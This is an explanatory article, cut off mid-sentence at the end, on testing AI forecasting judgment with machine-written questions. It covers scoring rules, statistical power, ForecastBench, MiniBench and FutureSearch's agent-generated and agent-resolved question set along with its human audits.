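# Automatically generated forecasting questions as a test of AI judgment

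## Forecasting questions, scores and how many questions a test needs

A forecasting question asks about a future event and comes with written criteria for how and when to decide the answer. Forecasters answer with probabilities, and once the outcome is known, a scoring rule turns each probability and its outcome into a number. The practice exists because ordinary predictions are hard to score. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, observe that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 10% or as high as 90%, so a pundit who uses the phrase can deny having been wrong if the event doesn't happen.

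Psychologists first used tournaments of forecasting questions to measure how well people judge world affairs. Researchers now put the same kind of question to language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly because a model cannot have memorised the answer to a question about next month. Software has also started to write the questions and score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. How much such a test reveals about a model's judgment depends on the questions, the scoring rule and, more than people tend to expect, the number of questions.

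### One question, from writing to resolution

Between 27 September and 2 October 2025, FutureSearch, a company that builds web-research agents from language models, used its agents to generate 1,499 questions about the rest of the year. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes the system. One question was whether Blue Origin's New Glenn rocket would lift off on a second orbital mission between 15 October and 31 December 2025, Universal Time.

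The detailed wording prevents disputes about the answer. Without a start date, nobody could say whether an early launch counts. The question also needs a time zone, because a launch late on New Year's Eve in Florida would be before the deadline in local time but after it in UTC. Even "lift off" needs a definition, since a rocket can light its engines and stay on the pad.

FutureSearch's agents gathered evidence from the web between 21 and 27 October, and models then turned the evidence into probabilities. New Glenn took off with two spacecraft bound for Mars on 13 November, at 3:55 p.m. Florida time, according to NASA's *ESCAPADE Launch* (2025). CSIS's *How Important Is Blue Origin’s Second New Glenn Launch?* (2025) confirms that this was the rocket's second launch, so the correct answer is yes. Another group of agents resolved the whole batch between 15 and 22 January 2026, which means they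 decided which answers had turned out to be correct. One question depended on data collection that a US government shutdown halted. Organisers annul such questions, withdrawing them from scoring, because nobody can resolve them fairly.

FutureSearch wrote its questions in one batch. Other tests resolve continuously, with new questions opening as the outcomes of old ones become known. ForecastBench (2025), a public benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, updates its question bank daily and draws 1,000 questions for language models every two weeks. The forecasting platform Metaculus runs MiniBench, a small contest for AI forecasters, in successive two-week rounds of about 60 questions each, and has automated both writing and resolving the questions (Metaculus, 2026).

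### Live tests, backtests and the human yardsticks

A live test collects forecasts before anyone knows the outcomes. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) treat this as the gold standard in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, though they note that results can take months or years. In a backtest, the model forecasts events that have already been decided, using only what people knew at some earlier date. The scores are available immediately, but they are meaningful only if there is no leakage, which is any way that information about the outcome reaches the forecaster before it forecasts.

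A single test can combine live forecasting and backtesting. Google released Gemini 3 Pro near the end of 2025, after FutureSearch had finished its October research. Bosse and colleagues included the model anyway by giving it the notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 had collected and telling it that the date was still October. The questions and notes were written before the events, but Gemini gave some of its probabilities afterward, so for that model the exercise was partly a backtest.

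Superforecasters and pro forecasters serve as the human standard. The name "superforecaster" comes from a tournament that the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2013. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite groups each year. Tetlock and colleagues found that these forecasters did not slip back toward the average the next year, which suggests that they had not merely been lucky. Good Judgment, the company that now certifies superforecasters, requires people to answer at least 100 questions on its public site before it will consider them, according to Hatch in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*. Metaculus pays pro forecasters, whom it chooses based on their multi-year records on its own platform. It says they have each forecast at least 176 resolved questions, with a median above 900.

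### The Brier score and the peer score

The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave New Glenn an 80% chance scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and someone who gave it 30% scores 0.49. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25.

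Metaculus builds its scores on logarithms instead. The log score, as Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines it, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened: 0 for a perfect forecast, and more negative the worse it gets. The peer score takes a forecaster's log score, subtracts each other participant's log score on the same question, averages those differences and multiplies by 100. A positive number means better than the others on average. Here is how three invented forecasters would have done on the New Glenn question:

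| Forecast | Brier score | Log score | Peer score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.04 | −0.22 | +63.4 |
| 60% | 0.16 | −0.51 | +20.3 |
| 30% | 0.49 | −1.20 | −83.7 |

The peer scores on a question always add up to zero. A peer score therefore measures how well someone did relative to the other forecasters on that question, and the same forecast would score lower against stronger competitors. On its main platform, Metaculus averages a person's score over the time a question is open. Its bot tournaments mostly use a "spot" version, which counts only the forecast in place at one chosen moment.

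Both rules are "proper", which means that a forecaster gets the best score on average by stating the probability they really believe. For the Brier score, if the true chance is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when q equals p.

Some scoring rules fail this test. In an example from Metaculus, a forecaster predicts whether a fair die will land on six, and the score is the probability they gave to the correct outcome. The honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average, while a dishonest 5% scores 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration. Under the log score, the honest answer does best, averaging −0.45, against −0.54 for 5% and −0.51 for 30%. The honest answer is also best under the peer score, because the other participants' scores don't depend on your answer, so subtracting them doesn't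 change which answer is best.

The two rules do differ in how heavily they penalize near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong. The worst possible Brier score on a question is 1, whereas the log score has no floor. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% improves the log score by 0.009 if the event happens and lowers it by 2.3 if it doesn't. Metaculus limits this penalty by keeping yes/no forecasts between 0.1% and 99.9%.

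A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasts the best score on average, but not necessarily the best chance of finishing first. Paleka and colleagues give a toy case in which one hidden coin toss decides whether a long series of flips will come up heads two-thirds of the time or one-third. The honest forecast for each flip is 50%. Yet if one gambler forecasts two-thirds for every flip and another forecasts one-third, one of them will almost always win. Errors in resolving questions can also penalise honest forecasts. If the organisers resolve one question in twenty the wrong way, events with a 99% chance will be recorded as happening only about 94% of the time, so a forecast of 94% will score best.

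### Calibration and refinement

An average Brier score mixes two different abilities. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies: of the events to which a forecaster gives 70%, about 70% should happen. Refinement is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. (Tetlock's word for it is "resolution", as in Harvard Kennedy School's *How Should Policymakers Use Forecasting*, which invites confusion with deciding a question's answer.)

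To pull the two apart, one sorts the forecasts into bins, say 0–10%, 10–20% and so on. Bosse and colleagues use ten bins and this formula:

Brier = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)² − (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō)

N is the number of forecasts and nₖ the number in bin k. The average forecast in that bin is fₖ, the share of its events that happened is oₖ, and ō is the share that happened across the whole set, known as the base rate. In words, the Brier score equals calibration error, minus refinement, plus an uncertainty term that depends only on the base rate and is the same for every forecaster. (With forecasts grouped into bins the equation is very nearly exact; it becomes exact when all the forecasts in a bin are identical.)

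The formula shows why good calibration alone is a poor sign of judgment. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals, with one question per cardinal on whether he will become pope. A forecaster who knows nothing about the Church can answer 1% every time. One of the 100 cardinals does become pope, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated, but they don't distinguish between the cardinals. Refinement is therefore zero, and the Brier score equals the uncertainty term, 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099.

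A second forecaster follows the news and gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the rest. This forecaster's calibration is worse, because one in five of the 10% forecasts came true. The calibration error adds about 0.0005 to the Brier score, but refinement subtracts 0.0019, so the score drops to 0.0085. Despite the worse calibration, these forecasts were more informative about who the next pope would be.

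On FutureSearch's 1,499 questions, GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5, with a calibration error of 0.015 against 0.018. But its Brier score was worse, 0.155 against 0.149, because it was less able to distinguish events that happened from those that didn't (0.067 against 0.076, where higher is better). About 29% of the events happened. A forecaster who knew this rate in advance and gave it as the probability for every question would have had no calibration error, but a Brier score of about 0.207.

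A Brier score is hard to interpret without knowing how often the events in the question set happen. Always forecasting that base rate scores 0.25 on a set where half the events happen and 0.0475 on a set where one in twenty does. This is one reason test-makers adjust for the difficulty of the questions.

### Why a test needs hundreds of questions

New Glenn flew, but we can't tell from that whether the chance in late October 2025 was 55% or 95%. No later evidence will settle it, because we can't rerun that autumn. A 70% forecast on a single question can't be right or wrong the way an answer to a sum can. Telling forecasters apart takes many questions, more than one might expect.

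In a set of questions where every event has a 70% chance of happening, one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. When the event happens, their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.16, so the better forecaster gains 0.07. When it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, so the better forecaster loses 0.13. The better forecaster's average advantage is 0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01 per question. The standard deviation of the per-question difference is about 0.092, roughly nine times that advantage.

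That noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions averaged. Researchers commonly ask for 80% power at the 5% level, which means a four-in-five chance of detecting a real gap and a one-in-twenty chance of finding a gap between two equally good forecasters. The number of questions needed is then ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.092 / 0.01)², or about 660. If the weaker forecaster's probability is 65% instead of 60%, the number quadruples to roughly 2,600.

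With 100 questions, the same test would detect the ten-point gap only about one time in five. The worse forecaster would get the better score whenever fewer than 65 of the 100 events happened, which would occur about 12% of the time if each event had a 70% chance.

Real forecasters' errors vary from question to question rather than staying at ten points, so a simulation with more varied errors is a useful check. Metaculus Journal's *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* ran a thousand simulations in which true probabilities were drawn at random between 0 and 1. One forecaster gave the true probabilities, and the others gave forecasts with varying amounts of noise added. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time. In a tournament of 50 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points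 on average beat the perfect one about 24% of the time.

These figures apply when all the questions are independent. FutureSearch's set also included a question on whether New Glenn would launch the ESCAPADE mission within the same dates, and a single launch settled both questions. Correlated pairs like that add less information than two unrelated questions, so a test that includes them needs more questions.

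Tournaments with human participants struggle to include enough questions. Metaculus Pros forecast around 100 questions per bot tournament, and in spring 2026, the difference between a team of Pros and a team of bots on 99 shared questions was not statistically significant. Adding questions would take much more work. An expert whom FutureSearch hired to check resolutions needed 13 minutes per question on average, even with AI help. At that rate, resolving 660 questions would take more than 140 hours, not counting the time to write or forecast on them.

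This arithmetic is the main argument for machine-written questions. According to FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale*, it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one, and FutureSearch's agents wrote 1,499 in under a week. If those questions were independent and resembled the 70% example, a test of that size would detect the ten-point gap about 99% of the time.

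## Questions produced by template from public data

A simpler way to produce many questions is to fill in templates, which doesn't require a language model. A program takes a series of numbers that an institution already publishes, inserts the series' name and a date into a prewritten sentence, and later gets the answer from the same series. One template produces questions about whether the number of protests in a given country, such as Niger, will rise by at least 10% from this month's figure.

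### How ForecastBench turns a data series into a score

ForecastBench gets half of its questions this way. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, list five sources for these dataset questions:

| Source | What the series track | Questions in the 2024 bank |
|---|---|---|
| ACLED | Armed conflict and protests, by country | 3,220 |
| Yahoo Finance | Share prices | 509 |
| Wikipedia | Facts that change over time, such as chess players' ratings | 428 |
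| FRED | Economic statistics | 166 |
| DBnomics | Statistics from many agencies, including French weather readings | 52 |

ACLED, which records protests and battles, supplied almost three-quarters of the questions in the pool. To keep questions about these events from dominating the test, ForecastBench samples equally from each source and then spreads the sample across subjects.

The other half of the test consists of market questions, which people wrote for Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. ForecastBench copies them, favouring those that attract a lot of trading. Each needs only one forecast, and the original platform decides the answer. One example is whether the Cavendish banana's share of world banana exports will drop below half before 2035.

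One example is a ForecastBench dataset question about the temperature in Abbeville, a town in northern France. On 12 July 2024, ForecastBench froze its question set, fixing which questions to ask and recording the latest value of each series. The latest value for the Abbeville weather station was a daily average of 17.95 °C. The template asked for the probability that the daily average would be higher on a later date than on 21 July, the day forecasts were due. Forecasters saw the 17.95 °C reading only as a hint, because the question used the 21 July temperature as its baseline.

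The Abbeville question called for eight forecasts, because the template repeats for dates 7, 30, 90, 180 and 365 days ahead and three, five and ten years ahead. The first date was 28 July 2024 and the last is 19 July 2034. Every night a program downloads the newest data and scores the forecasts whose dates have arrived. If a model skips a dataset question, ForecastBench records a forecast of 50%.

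The schedule has changed little since then. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, says the program samples the questions ten days ahead, publishes them at midnight UTC and closes entries at 23:59 the same day. In the original design, the ten days left time to survey human forecasters, and AI teams got a single day so that they had less chance to game the test.

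Each set now has 500 questions, 250 of them dataset questions. The original sets had 1,000, because they also included pairs of questions for which a model had to give the probability of every combination of answers. With eight dates for each dataset question, an original set required about 11,250 forecasts, by the ForecastBench team's count.

The short dates allow ForecastBench's preliminary leaderboard, which uses only dataset questions, to rank a new entry after about ten days, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The main leaderboard, which adds market questions, takes 50 days. The long dates have not contributed any results yet, because no three-year forecast can resolve before July 2027.

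### MiniBench, a tournament every two weeks

Metaculus uses templates in MiniBench to give bot developers faster feedback. Each round has $1,000 in prizes and draws its questions from FRED, Google Trends, share prices and Metaculus's site, according to Metaculus's *Spring AI Forecasting Benchmark is Starting*. Metaculus planned to add questions written by language models later.

The company's main bot tournament is much slower. It runs three times a year with 300 to 500 questions, most of them imported from the regular site, and a $50,000 prize pool. Developers who entered in fall 2025 waited until about February 2026 for final results.

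Metaculus expected MiniBench to be "slightly noisier" than the main tournament, and its *MiniBench* page says the speed comes "at the cost of some question quality (length, diversity, and quantity)".

"Slightly" looks optimistic. In the earlier example, where two forecasters say 70% and 60% about events with a 70% chance, it takes some 660 questions to detect the difference reliably. A round of 60 questions would detect it about 13% of the time, and the worse forecaster would finish ahead in roughly one round out of six. A developer who keeps or drops a change after one round is therefore mostly reacting to luck. Eleven rounds would supply the 660 questions in about five months, but MiniBench exists so that developers can change their bots between rounds, so the pooled scores may not describe any single bot.

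### FutureX and numbers that nobody has published yet

FutureX, another live test, builds its questions from websites and doesn't restrict them to yes-or-no answers. Questions from August 2026 in *Futurex Online* include whether the chipmaker Analog Devices would report adjusted earnings of at least $3.00 a share, and which category the US weather agency's September outlook would assign to New Mexico. One of the options for New Mexico reads "the outcome be below normal", which suggests that a program pasted a phrase into a template.

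Another question was how many diabetes-treatment items the National Health Service would report for England in 2025/26. The instructions were to return only the exact published number. Such an answer can be close or far off, but without a probability it can't show whether the model is well calibrated.

The diabetes question is also odd as a forecast. The year it covers ended in March 2026, so pharmacists had already dispensed every item and only the total was unpublished. Economists call this kind of estimate a nowcast. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a live test entirely from nowcasts of sixteen US indicators, including GDP, consumer prices, payrolls and housing starts.

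Four models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3) estimated each figure every hour from the last week of the month it covered until its official release. For the March consumer price index, that meant from the end of March until 10 April. The releases ran from December 2025 to early May 2026. Zhao and colleagues compared the estimates mainly with the Bloomberg consensus, which is the median estimate of a panel of professional economists. They also included nowcasts from five regional Federal Reserve banks and a standard statistical program that extrapolates each series from its past values.

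Their headline score rewards accuracy on the figures that move share prices. For each release, they take the gap between a model's last estimate and the consensus, scale it by the usual size of surprises in that indicator, and multiply by the effect that such surprises have historically had on the S&P 500. The result is a predicted market move for the window from 5 minutes before the release to 30 minutes after it. The score is then

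(SS_consensus − SS_model) / (SS_consensus + SS_model)

where SS_model is the sum of squared differences between predicted and actual moves, and SS_consensus is the same sum for someone who expects no surprise and therefore no move. Zero means as good as the consensus, and higher is better.

GPT-5 scored +0.004, a statistical tie with the economists. The other three models scored below the consensus, though two of them beat the statistical program and the smaller Qwen3 roughly matched it. The models were strongest on production and housing and weakest on prices and spending. The consumer price index, retail sales and the PCE price index accounted for 87% of the average model's shortfall. Three checks found no sign that the models had copied the consensus or the Federal Reserve nowcasts.

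These scores look tiny partly because most half-hour movement in share prices is unrelated to the release. If surprises explained a tenth of the variation, someone who knew every figure in advance would score only about 0.05. Compared with that, +0.004 is still small, but less so than it looks.

A second trial, in July and August 2026, compared three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model scored −0.080 with a plain prompt and −0.055 with a financial-analysis plug-in, a difference that could be chance. A team of agents, in which one did the research and another checked it independently, scored +0.020. The team stayed closer to the economists' consensus. Its predicted surprises averaged 0.26 on the scale of past surprises, compared with 0.97 for the plain prompt and 0.62 for the actual surprises. It also got the direction right 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the plain prompt. Part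 of the improvement therefore came from choosing when to stay close to the economists' forecasts, which is a kind of judgment, though two months of releases is limited evidence for it.

The evidence is thin throughout the project. The models produced hundreds of thousands of nowcasts, but the sixteen indicators had at most about 80 releases over five months. Zhao and colleagues also simulated hourly $1 bets on the ranges that Polymarket offers for each figure. GPT-5 placed 1,423 of these bets on GDP in the March window, and a single GDP figure settled all of them. The models did well against the Federal Reserve nowcasts on GDP and unemployment and did worse than the economists on inflation, but those comparisons are based on only a handful of announcements.

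### Clean answers, linked outcomes and base rates

Zhao and colleagues showed how important it is to collect forecasts before the answers exist. When they let the models keep forecasting for five days after a release, the estimates jumped to the official figure as soon as the models could find it online.

Judging by the design, these questions should almost always resolve correctly, because the program only has to fetch two numbers and compare them, and nobody has to interpret a phrase such as "lift off". Still, ForecastBench uses the latest available data, so a yes can become a no if an agency revises a figure. An agency can also stop collecting the data, as happened in the US government shutdown that spoiled one of FutureSearch's questions. Templates can contain bugs too. In the ForecastBench paper's printed example of a Metaculus question, the introduction given to the model names Manifold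 as the source of the forecasts.

The weaknesses are in the content of the questions. Four of Abbeville's eight dates fall in late July of later years. If late-July temperatures have the same spread every year, each of those four answers is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", but all four depend on how hot 21 July 2024 was. They are all "no" if that day was the hottest of the five, which has a one-in-five chance. If the answers were independent, the chance would be one in sixteen.

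Answers are also correlated across questions. Drawing equally from each source puts about 50 Yahoo Finance questions in each set, and share prices tend to rise and fall together. If the correlation between any two answers were only 0.1, the 50 questions would be equivalent to 50 / (1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 8.5, independent questions for comparing two forecasters who each give every share the same probability. Karger and colleagues made use of such links in the original paired questions. They point out that a record high for the S&P 500 is closely related to a US recession but not to a Spanish World Cup win.

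Repetition makes this worse because, with only 52 DBnomics questions in the 2024 bank, an equal draw would bring back nearly all of them every two weeks. New rounds help by adding new weather and new markets, and ForecastBench had data from 33 rounds by August 2026, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026). But the number of rounds is a better guide than the number of forecasts to how much evidence the test has produced.

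A forecaster can also score well by looking up base rates. On 21 July, you could check how the temperature in Abbeville ranks among past late-July days. If it was hotter than 80% of them, the chance that a late-July day in some later year will be hotter is about 20%. Someone who does this every time will average a Brier score of about 0.167, against 0.25 for always answering 50%. (If the day was hotter than a share u of past days, the expected score is u(1 − u), which averages one-sixth when every rank is equally likely.) The January date is easier still, since Abbeville is almost certain to be colder in January than in July.

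In April 2026, Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, argued in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that dataset questions suit AI because they come with long histories and clear base rates. It added that developers now know the sources and can tune their systems to them. The company has an obvious interest in the matter and did not measure either effect. But the Forecasting Research Institute agrees that models may have an advantage on dataset questions, since these involve looking up a lot of data and establishing base rates.

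Good Judgment also remarks that nobody would have hired superforecasters to predict next month's temperature in a city, because meteorological models do that. This suggests that a model's score on dataset questions is better evidence of judgment if it beats the score of a program that only extrapolates the series. The statistical baseline in the nowcasting test is useful because it allows that comparison.

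In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced updated dataset questions for the fall, along with quantile questions, which ask for a value instead of the probability that the answer is yes. Dominus still listed both as upcoming on 21 August. No announcement of their release was known as of early December, so it is unconfirmed whether either is in use.

A quantile question might ask for the temperature that Abbeville has a 90% chance of staying below. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such forecasts are usually scored by pinball loss. At the 90% level, every degree by which the outcome exceeds the forecast adds 0.9 points to the penalty, and every degree by which it falls short adds 0.1. The penalty for a forecast of 22 °C is therefore 2.7 points if the temperature is 25 °C and 0.3 if it is 19 °C. Because of this imbalance,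 forecasters do best on average by giving their honest 90% value. Quantile questions would address Good Judgment's further objection that ForecastBench contains only yes/no questions, and they would test how well a model can estimate the spread of outcomes. They wouldn't do much about base rates, because a forecaster can get the quantiles from past July temperatures too.

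## Questions written and resolved by language-model agents

Templates can only produce questions about numbers that some institution already publishes. For other questions, such as whether a court will merge two appeals or a regulator will approve a particular drug, someone has to write each one separately and later look up what happened. FutureSearch's system, which produced the New Glenn question, uses web-searching language-model agents for both tasks. FutureSearch also paid experienced forecasters to check samples of the results.

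### From 2,500 texts to 1,499 questions

The process starts with a seed, a piece of text that suggests a subject. Bosse and colleagues used 2,500 of them. GDELT, a project that catalogues world news, supplied 1,800 recent articles, and Media Cloud, a similar project, supplied 200. The other 500 were a stock-picking tool's explanations of long-term revenue forecasts, one for each company in the S&P 500. Without seeds, models tended to repeat themselves and propose topics that were out of date or too broad for precise questions.

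An agent reads each seed, searches the web and proposes up to seven rough questions. In earlier trials without web search, models invented sources for the answers and wrote questions about things that could no longer happen. One question was whether a space mission would fly by the end of 2025, although the organisers had already postponed it to 2026. The 2,500 seeds yielded 14,073 rough questions, an average of about 5.6 per seed.

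A second agent turns each rough question into a finished one, with a title, background and exact criteria. One finished question was whether OFAC, the US Treasury office that administers sanctions, would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organisations to its main blacklist under either of two executive orders between 15 October and 31 December 2025 (UTC).

The finished question specifies the list, the number, the legal basis and the dates. A rough version might have been "Will the US sanction more Venezuelans this year?", which leaves unclear, for example, whether a visa ban or a single name added to an obscure list would count.

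FutureSearch's instructions for this step require the source that decides the answer to exist by the deadline, so a question can't depend on a consulting firm happening to publish a report. The agent should replace vague events with measurable ones, such as more than ten missiles fired within 24 hours instead of "war". It should move numerical thresholds to where the outcome is most uncertain, ideally so that a reasonable forecast falls between 30% and 70%. A person should be able to check the answer in about ten minutes.

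Four more agents then examine each finished question:

| Check | What the agent judges | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | Whether more research and better judgment should improve the forecast | "Great", the top of four grades |
| Ambiguity | Whether people who read the source would agree on the answer | "Great", the top of four grades |
| Resolvability | Whether an agent with the same tools could find the answer later | "Very certainly yes", meaning a chance above 95% |
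| Forecast | How likely the event is | None in the end |

FutureSearch had planned to drop trivial questions, those with forecasts below 2% or above 98%, but kept them because there were so few.

The last step removes duplicates. A program converts each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and groups questions with similar embeddings. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then judges whether any two in a group are effectively the same question. The earlier checks and this step left 1,499 questions, about one in nine of the original set.

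Bosse and colleagues later had a model compare 180 random pairs of questions on the same topic and found no duplicates. That is weak evidence, because random pairs would rarely include a duplicate even if the set contained some. The check drew 15 of the more than 56,000 possible pairs in the largest topic, which had 337 questions. Removing duplicates also doesn't remove different questions with linked outcomes, so two questions about the same New Glenn launch both stayed in the set.

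FutureSearch justifies this heavy filtering by arguing that recognising a good question is much easier than writing one. That seems plausible, but neither of its human audits compared questions that passed the checks with questions that failed. The audits therefore measure the quality of the set, but not how much the checks improved it.

### How the agents decide the answers

Three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer in January 2026. Two used the same prompt and the third used a different one. If the three did not all agree, a fourth agent, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, decided the answer.

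The three Gemini agents disagreed on 131 questions, or 8.7%. When two of them agreed, Opus, the tiebreaker, sided with those two 74% of the time, so it changed just over 30 answers, about 2% of the set. The 1,368 questions on which all three agents agreed had no further check, so any mistake they all made stayed in the results.

The prompt for this step required agents to read the criteria extremely literally, list every search they ran, and write an argument that would convince someone who had just lost a lot of money on the question. They also had to say where their reasoning was most likely to be wrong. A person who reviews the answers can spot bad ones more easily with this information.

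The agents almost never annulled a question. Gemini alone would have annulled none of the 1,499, and Opus annulled five. Bosse and colleagues attribute this to a bias in Gemini, which tended to accept search snippets without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. The prompt may also have contributed. The published version allows only yes or no as the answer and mentions annulment only briefly, in its instructions for the written argument and the list of weaknesses.

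### What the human audits found

In the first audit, outside expert forecasters rated 149 questions. They could accept a question, reject it softly as trivial or uninteresting, or reject it outright as ambiguous or flawed and unlikely to resolve successfully. The paper reports 122 acceptances (75.2%), 25 soft rejections (16.8%) and 12 hard rejections (8.1%), which add up to 159. The 122 must be a misprint for 112, which is 75.2% of 149 and brings the total to 149.

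The experts rejected a quarter of the questions, although the pipeline was supposed to keep only those that its agents had rated "great" for both quality and clarity. Bosse and colleagues don't report whether more than one expert rated each question, so we can't tell how much the rejections reflect individual taste. Most of the rejections were for dullness, which matters less for scoring than ambiguity does.

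The second audit checked the answers. FutureSearch drew 100 questions at random, and one expert forecaster resolved them carefully with AI help. The expert concluded that three should be annulled because the sources allowed by the criteria did not have the data. In one case, this was due to the US government shutdown. The other two questions relied on sources that did not publish the required figure at all, a mistake the resolvability agent was supposed to catch by opening the source and reading the current value.

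The automated resolver made four errors on the same 100 questions. It recorded one yes that should have been a no, one no that should have been a yes, and a yes or no on two of the three questions that it should have annulled.

Bosse and colleagues turn these counts into rates by assuming, before seeing any data, that every possible rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely. Statisticians call this a uniform or Beta(1,1) prior. After k failures in n questions, the estimated rate is (k + 1) / (n + 2):

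- Questions needing annulment: (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.1% to 8.4%.
- Wrong resolutions: (4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%.

The paper's headline figures of 96% sound questions and 95% accurate answers come from these estimates, so they are slightly lower than the raw counts would give. Applying the same method to only the two reversed answers gives a rate of 2.9%, with an interval from 0.6% to 7.0%.

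The annulment estimate implies that about 59 of the 1,499 questions should have been annulled, and the low end of the interval implies about 16. The resolver annulled five, so dozens of questions probably counted toward the models' scores even though nobody could properly establish their answers.

One person supplied the correct answers for this audit, and no second expert checked them. That person also had AI help, so an error made by both the AI helper and the resolver could have gone unnoticed.

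### The comparison with Metaculus

Bosse and colleagues write in their abstract that the system produces sound questions more often than Metaculus does. Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions, compared with an estimated 3.9% for the generated set. Elsewhere in the paper, they more cautiously call the two rates "comparable".

Sampling error alone makes the claim uncertain, though it has some support. The interval of 1.1% to 8.4% just includes 8%. If the true rate were 8%, a sample of 100 would contain three or fewer bad questions about 4% of the time. Reliably distinguishing a rate of 4% from one of 8% would require about 300 hand-resolved questions, or about 65 hours of work at 13 minutes each.

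I worry more about whether the two rates measure the same thing. Metaculus's rate counts official decisions over the platform's whole history, including questions that stayed open for years while circumstances changed. FutureSearch's questions all closed within eleven weeks. On Metaculus, forecasters with points at stake also look for faults in the wording and complain about them, whereas one hired expert looked for faults in the generated questions. A fair comparison would give the same expert an unlabeled mix of human-written and machine-written questions with similar closing dates.

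The result also depends on which audit is used. The experts in the first audit rejected 8.1% of the questions as flawed, which would put the generator level with Metaculus. The evidence supports the claim that agents can write questions about as sound as those on a good human-run platform, but it doesn't establish that they write better ones.

Annulment rates also miss questions that have a clear answer but were already settled before forecasting began. One FutureSearch question was whether the US government would have a shutdown of at least five consecutive days between 15 October and 31 December 2025. A shutdown had begun on 1 October and was still going when the research agents started work on 21 October, so the answer was already yes unless the full criteria required a new shutdown.

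FutureSearch later cut the set from 1,499 questions to 1,417, removing any with ambiguous criteria, a risk of wrong resolution, or an outcome that people could have known before the question was posed (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents*).

Most of the removed questions had the answer yes. The original set had 436 yeses and 1,058 noes, and FutureSearch's released version has 385 and 1,027. If no answers changed, the filter removed 12% of the yeses and 3% of the noes. Early answers would produce this pattern, because a question is settled for good once its event happens but stays open until then. The 82 removals are 5.5% of the original set, which is more than the estimated annulment rate. However, Liptay and colleagues describe their filters as conservative, and the filters probably removed some sound questions too.

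### Where the resolver goes wrong

A question can pass every check and still be resolved incorrectly, as the OFAC question was. OFAC's blacklist is a public database, so the question has an exact answer. But the agents couldn't fill in search forms, click to load more of a page, or reliably pull a particular value out of a long PDF, so they relied on ordinary search results. The Gemini agents found no report of the additions and wrongly took that to mean there weren't any.

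Bosse and colleagues found these limits in nearly every agent they had tried, except OpenAI's Operator, which controls a web browser. The resolver usually did well anyway because most facts of interest appear in several places. Agents that can use a browser should make fewer errors of this kind, so the January 2026 error rate may not apply to a resolver built today.

Changes to web pages cause a different problem. One question was whether the US transportation department would list any 2025 awards from a road-safety grant programme on its website between mid-October and the end of December. By January, the current page could show that the awards were listed, but not when they first appeared. Gemini based its answer on a "last updated" date inside the window. Depending on the prompt, Opus either recognised that it couldn't verify the date or found copies of the page from the right period in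 the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages.

The hardest questions to resolve require proof that something obscure did not happen. A United States attack on Greenland would be widely reported, so a lack of news reports is good evidence that it did not happen. A lack of reports is much weaker evidence that Italy or the EU did not finance, or invite bids for, an East African extension of the Blue-Raman undersea cable, because news outlets might not cover a bid notice posted on a procurement website.

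Tests on prediction markets suggest that models' accuracy in settling questions depends heavily on the subject. In a Chainlink Labs study described in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o settled 1,660 markets on Polymarket and was right 89.3% of the time. Answers that people submitted to UMA, a service that settles such markets, were 98.2% accurate. UMA's own bot was only 75% accurate, partly because it was asked many questions before their deadlines had passed.

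*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that Chainlink's approach was 99.7% accurate on sports but only 84–85% accurate on politics and cryptocurrency. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models should do better. But sports questions are easier to resolve because many sites repeat the official score, while FutureSearch's questions are mostly about politics, regulation and economics. Even if the average error rate is 5%, the rate on obscure questions could be much higher.

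### How wrong answers change the scores

Let d be the distance between a forecast and what really happened, so that a 90% forecast for an event that occurred has d = 0.1. Its Brier score should be d². If the resolver records the opposite answer, the score becomes (1 − d)² instead. When a random share e of the answers is flipped, the average score is

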